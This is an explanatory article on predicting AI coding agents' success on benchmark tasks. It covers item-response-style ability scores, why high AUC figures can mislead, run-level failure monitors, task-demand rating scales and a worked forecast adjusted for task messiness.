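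An agent's ability is the sum of a score for its language model and a score for its scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 3.33 and Terminus 2, a plain scaffold, scores −0.49, so together they have an ability of 2.84. This agent has a 98% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for SWE-bench Verified (−0.87). Its chance is 48% on a task of average difficulty for GSO (2.91), where agents have to make programs run almost as fast as an expert's version.

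### Results on coding tasks

Ge and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, GSO and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. When they trained it on some of a benchmark's tasks and tested it on the rest, the AUC was between 0.76 and 0.84. A baseline that predicted each agent's average success rate for every task, using no information about the tasks, already scored between 0.66 and 0.73.

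Several of the 15 ratings resemble features of the Atari games, such as how hard it is to verify a solution (which concerns feedback), the risk of unintended side effects, and how much of the codebase the agent may need to understand. The rest include how unusual the task is, how much specialised knowledge it takes, and whether the description hints at the answer.

The paper doesn't report the weight of each rating, so it's unclear whether the ratings that resemble game features contributed much to the predictions. The table shows how the AUC changed as the rating model received more sources of information, always with 15 features.

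| Information available | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| And the state of the code | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| And the tests | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| And the correct solution | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

On GSO, nearly all the improvement came from using the correct solution. Benchmark designers have that solution, but people deciding whether to give an agent a real job usually don't, so the first two rows better indicate how well they could predict failure. The Terminal-Bench scores also relied partly on human judgment, because the rating model received the designers' label of easy, medium or hard.

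Predictions were less accurate for benchmarks left out of training. With the rubric ratings, the AUC was 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for the baseline. A model fitted to the results it was predicting scored 0.91. Adding embeddings to the ratings made both forecasts slightly worse, perhaps because embeddings pick up details of wording that don't carry over between benchmarks.

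Past results on the same task are among the best predictors of whether an agent will fail it. When a model and a scaffold had each been tested before, but not together, the average success rate of other agents on each task gave an AUC of about 0.84 on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Adding the new agent's estimated ability raised the AUC to between 0.92 and 0.94. But the method can't handle a model with no results, so it can't forecast how well the next generation of models will do until somebody has tested them.

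### Why a high AUC can mislead

AUC compares a random success with a random failure, and the two attempts may come from different agents as well as different tasks. If agent 1 succeeded on one task and agent 2 failed on another, the predictor gets the pair right when

θ₁ − b₁ > θ₂ − b₂

If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, b₁ and b₂ cancel, leaving the condition θ₁ > θ₂. This is often true, since strong agents produce most of the successes and weak agents most of the failures. Suppose a strong agent solves eight of ten tasks and a weak agent solves two. A random success comes from the strong agent 80% of the time, and a random failure comes from the weak agent 80% of the time. Both happen in 64% of pairs. In another 32%, the two attempts come from the same agent and tie, which counts as half. The AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although the predictor contains no information about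 any task.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) measured this effect using data from 497 agents and 5,230 tasks across 17 benchmarks. The tasks included web browsing, office work, mathematics and cybersecurity as well as coding.

| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUC | Pairs from the same benchmark in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the actual results | 0.937 | 100% |
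| Average for its benchmark | 0.806 | None, since all tie |
| One constant for every task | 0.715 | None, since all tie |
| Fitted values, shuffled at random | 0.610 | 50% |

An AUC of 0.8 can therefore come from a predictor that can't tell any two tasks in a benchmark apart. This weakens the headline figures in *Agent Psychometrics* but doesn't invalidate them. Ge and colleagues published their baseline, and the task features raised the AUC above it by roughly 0.07 to 0.12. The problem doesn't affect the effective horizon's AUC of 0.92, because Laidlaw and colleagues calculated it for one learning algorithm at a time.

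Krsteski and Meyer instead used rank correlation to compare predicted and fitted difficulty, after putting the tasks in each benchmark on a common scale. One of their main features was how uncertain a language model is as it reads about the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote out its reasoning about each task. Smaller models then read this text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point the researchers calculated the *entropy* of the model's predictions for the next token:

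H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is zero if the model is certain what comes next, and 0.69 if it considers two tokens equally likely.

Entropy from one small model had a rank correlation of 0.193 on new tasks from familiar benchmarks, compared with 0.086 for the length of the task's description. Combining entropy from five models with the other features raised the correlation to 0.399. The full set of features reached only 0.225 on benchmarks left out of training.

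In a variant with slightly higher correlations, the predictor correctly ranked two tasks from the same benchmark by difficulty 68% of the time if the benchmark was familiar and 60% if it wasn't, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied so much between unfamiliar benchmarks that the predictor was probably useless on some of them. However, the researchers estimate that it needs only about 1/25 as many tokens as measuring difficulty with ten runs per task.

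Some of the prediction error may come from faulty tasks. Fitted difficulty is based only on how often agents failed, and they also fail when the instructions omit something essential or the tests reject correct work. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit that found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. The predictor rated one faulty task, whose instructions left out necessary information, as about average in difficulty, but agents solved it only 9% of the time. A forecaster could look for broken tasks where predicted and actual results differ this much, although the paper gives only two examples.

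### Hard tasks and failing runs

Any forecast made before an agent starts gives every run of a task the same probability, so it can't identify which run will stall. Other researchers have built monitors that predict during a run whether it will fail, with reported AUCs of 0.85 to 0.94. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) asked whether such high scores come from recognising failing runs or only from recognising hard tasks.

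One example uses two tasks from Django, a web programming framework. An agent tried each task ten times and solved the first task nine times and the second task once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% chance of failure and every run of the second a 90% chance has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Among runs of the same task, its AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

The distortion is very large in real data. More than 99.93% of the success–failure pairs in the study's main collections came from different tasks or different models. In a collection of 80,036 coding runs, a predictor based only on how often the same model failed the same task had an AUC of 0.945 overall, but again only 0.50 within a task.

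Monitors that did follow the run were little better at the start. Within a task, their AUC in the early turns was mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. It rose to 0.60 after ten turns and 0.65 after twenty for agents built on older Llama 3 models, but stayed at about 0.50 for all twenty turns for a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. In another collection covering 17 models, failures were easiest to predict for the weakest model, while predictions for the strongest models were close to chance. These models differed in more than strength, but the pattern suggests that early monitoring may be least useful for the best agents.

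Task difficulty was more useful for deciding how to spend a limited token budget. In one simulation, an agent with two million tokens solved 53 of 500 tasks when it attempted them in order. It solved 162 when it favoured tasks that another model had often solved and that used few tokens. The two models' success rates correlated at 0.86 across tasks, so much of what made a task hard was common to both. The simulation also used each task's average token use, which a forecaster wouldn't have for new work. In a similar test, stopping runs that a monitor flagged as likely to fail did not help. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that a monitor would need an AUC of 0.84 to 0.93 among runs of the same task for stopping them to help.

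Rough human judgements made in advance also predicted failure well. LiveClawBench's designers had sorted its 134 tasks into three difficulty levels. Agents failed 31% of runs at the lowest level, 71% at the middle level and 96% at the highest. These labels and the type of task together gave an AUC of 0.83, while model identity alone gave 0.57, so differences between models explain little of the higher score. A designer's simple ranking is therefore a strong baseline for any elaborate set of features.

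### Rating what a task demands

Item response theory gives each task one difficulty, so it can't represent a task that is easy in most ways and impossible in one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks on 18 separate scales. A score of 0 means the task makes no demand of that kind, and the top score, 5+, has no upper limit. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

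A model's results on rated questions determine its ability score on each of the same scales. In the paper's example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average is 2.25 and the task's is 1.25, so comparing averages would predict success. Comparing each scale separately predicts failure, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. This comparison also shows which ability the model lacks, which a single fitted number can't do.

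Unlike fitted difficulty, the ratings don't depend on which other models have taken the test. One scale, *volume*, measures how much work a task combines. Ten simple additions marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one, but require no more mathematical skill. Another scale, *atypicality*, measures how unfamiliar a task is likely to be, which might have helped predict results on ARC-AGI-3.

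Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 kinds of test on a set of scales, then trained predictors on the results of 15 models. They report that these predictors did better than ones based on embeddings or fine-tuned language models, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. But their tests mostly required answering questions, while an agent also has to act. *Scales++* (2025) lists 16 of the scales, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and identifying relevant information, none of which covers whether a mistake can be undone.

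### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster has to estimate an agent's chances on two software tasks, and that each would take a skilled newcomer an hour. The first is clean, with one of METR's 16 messiness factors. The second is messy, with six. The calculation needs some assumptions:

- The agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, and METR's curve has a slope of 0.86.
- The curve describes a task of average messiness, which was 3.2 factors in METR's data.
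- Each extra factor lowers the success rate by 8.1 percentage points, as Kwa and colleagues estimated, and all factors count equally.

Length alone gives both tasks the same chance:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (1/2)^0.86) = 64%

The clean task has 2.2 fewer factors than average, which adds 18 points and gives 82%. The messy one has 2.8 more, which subtracts 23 points and gives 42%.

A fixed correction in percentage points can't be right for every agent, because it can push a probability below 0% or above 100%. The forecaster could instead apply the correction to difficulty, b. Near 50%, a change of 8.1 points corresponds to about 0.32 units of difficulty, so the messy task becomes 0.91 units harder than average and the clean one 0.71 units easier. The table compares the two corrections for this agent and for a newer one with a horizon of 40 hours.

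| Method | Clean, 2-hour agent | Messy, 2-hour agent | Clean, 40-hour agent | Messy, 40-hour agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 64% | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| Correction in percentage points | 82% | 42% | 114% | 73% |
| Correction in difficulty | 79% | 42% | 98% | 91% |

For the agent with the two-hour horizon, the choice of method hardly matters. By the second method, the messy task is as hard as an average 2.9-hour task, and the clean one is as hard as an average 26-minute task. For the newer agent, the first method gives an impossible success rate of 114% on the clean task. On the messy task, the first and second methods give failure rates of 27% and 9%, respectively. Data from older models can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because those models rarely had a 96% chance of success on hour-long tasks.

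Even the second correction could be wrong for a newer agent. The messiness factors partly reflect older models' weaknesses, and later training may have removed only some of them. The gap between messier and cleaner tasks held steady up to May 2025, but it has to shrink as success on clean tasks approaches 100%. The scaffold matters too, since a setting that preserves an agent's reasoning could make tasks that require gathering information much easier. A forecaster should therefore re-estimate the correction from a few dozen runs of the new agent before relying on it.

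### What to record before the test

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* shows some of the problems that testing such a forecast can run into. The post used an automated grader to rate features of tasks, and its author lists several doubts about the ratings. Some features were vaguely defined, and the author didn't always understand a task well enough to check its rating. Improving the analysis after seeing the results would also risk bias.

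A forecaster can avoid much of this by writing down the following before any run begins:

- The exact model, scaffold and memory settings, the budget for each run, and the number of attempts.
- The list of tasks, with a rule for excluding any that turn out to be broken.
- What counts as success, and whether a program or a person decides. A forecast of stalls also needs a definition that separates them from wrong answers, such as a set number of turns without progress.
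- The human time for each task, and whether it comes from someone who already knows the work.
- The rating of each feature, from people or models that have not seen any results, and the weight it will receive.
- A probability for every task, alongside rival forecasts from length alone, from a designer's simple ranking and, where they exist, from other agents' results.

The forecaster can then compare the methods' Brier scores and separately check how well each method ranks tasks of similar length for a single agent. The second check prevents a method from scoring well just by distinguishing better agents from worse ones.

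The test also needs enough tasks. If the 79% and 42% in the worked forecast were exactly right, then over many pairs of clean and messy tasks, the forecast from length alone would have an average Brier score of 0.24, and the corrected forecast 0.21. With one attempt per task, it would take about 100 tasks, half clean and half messy, before that difference was twice its standard error. A smaller correction would require more tasks.
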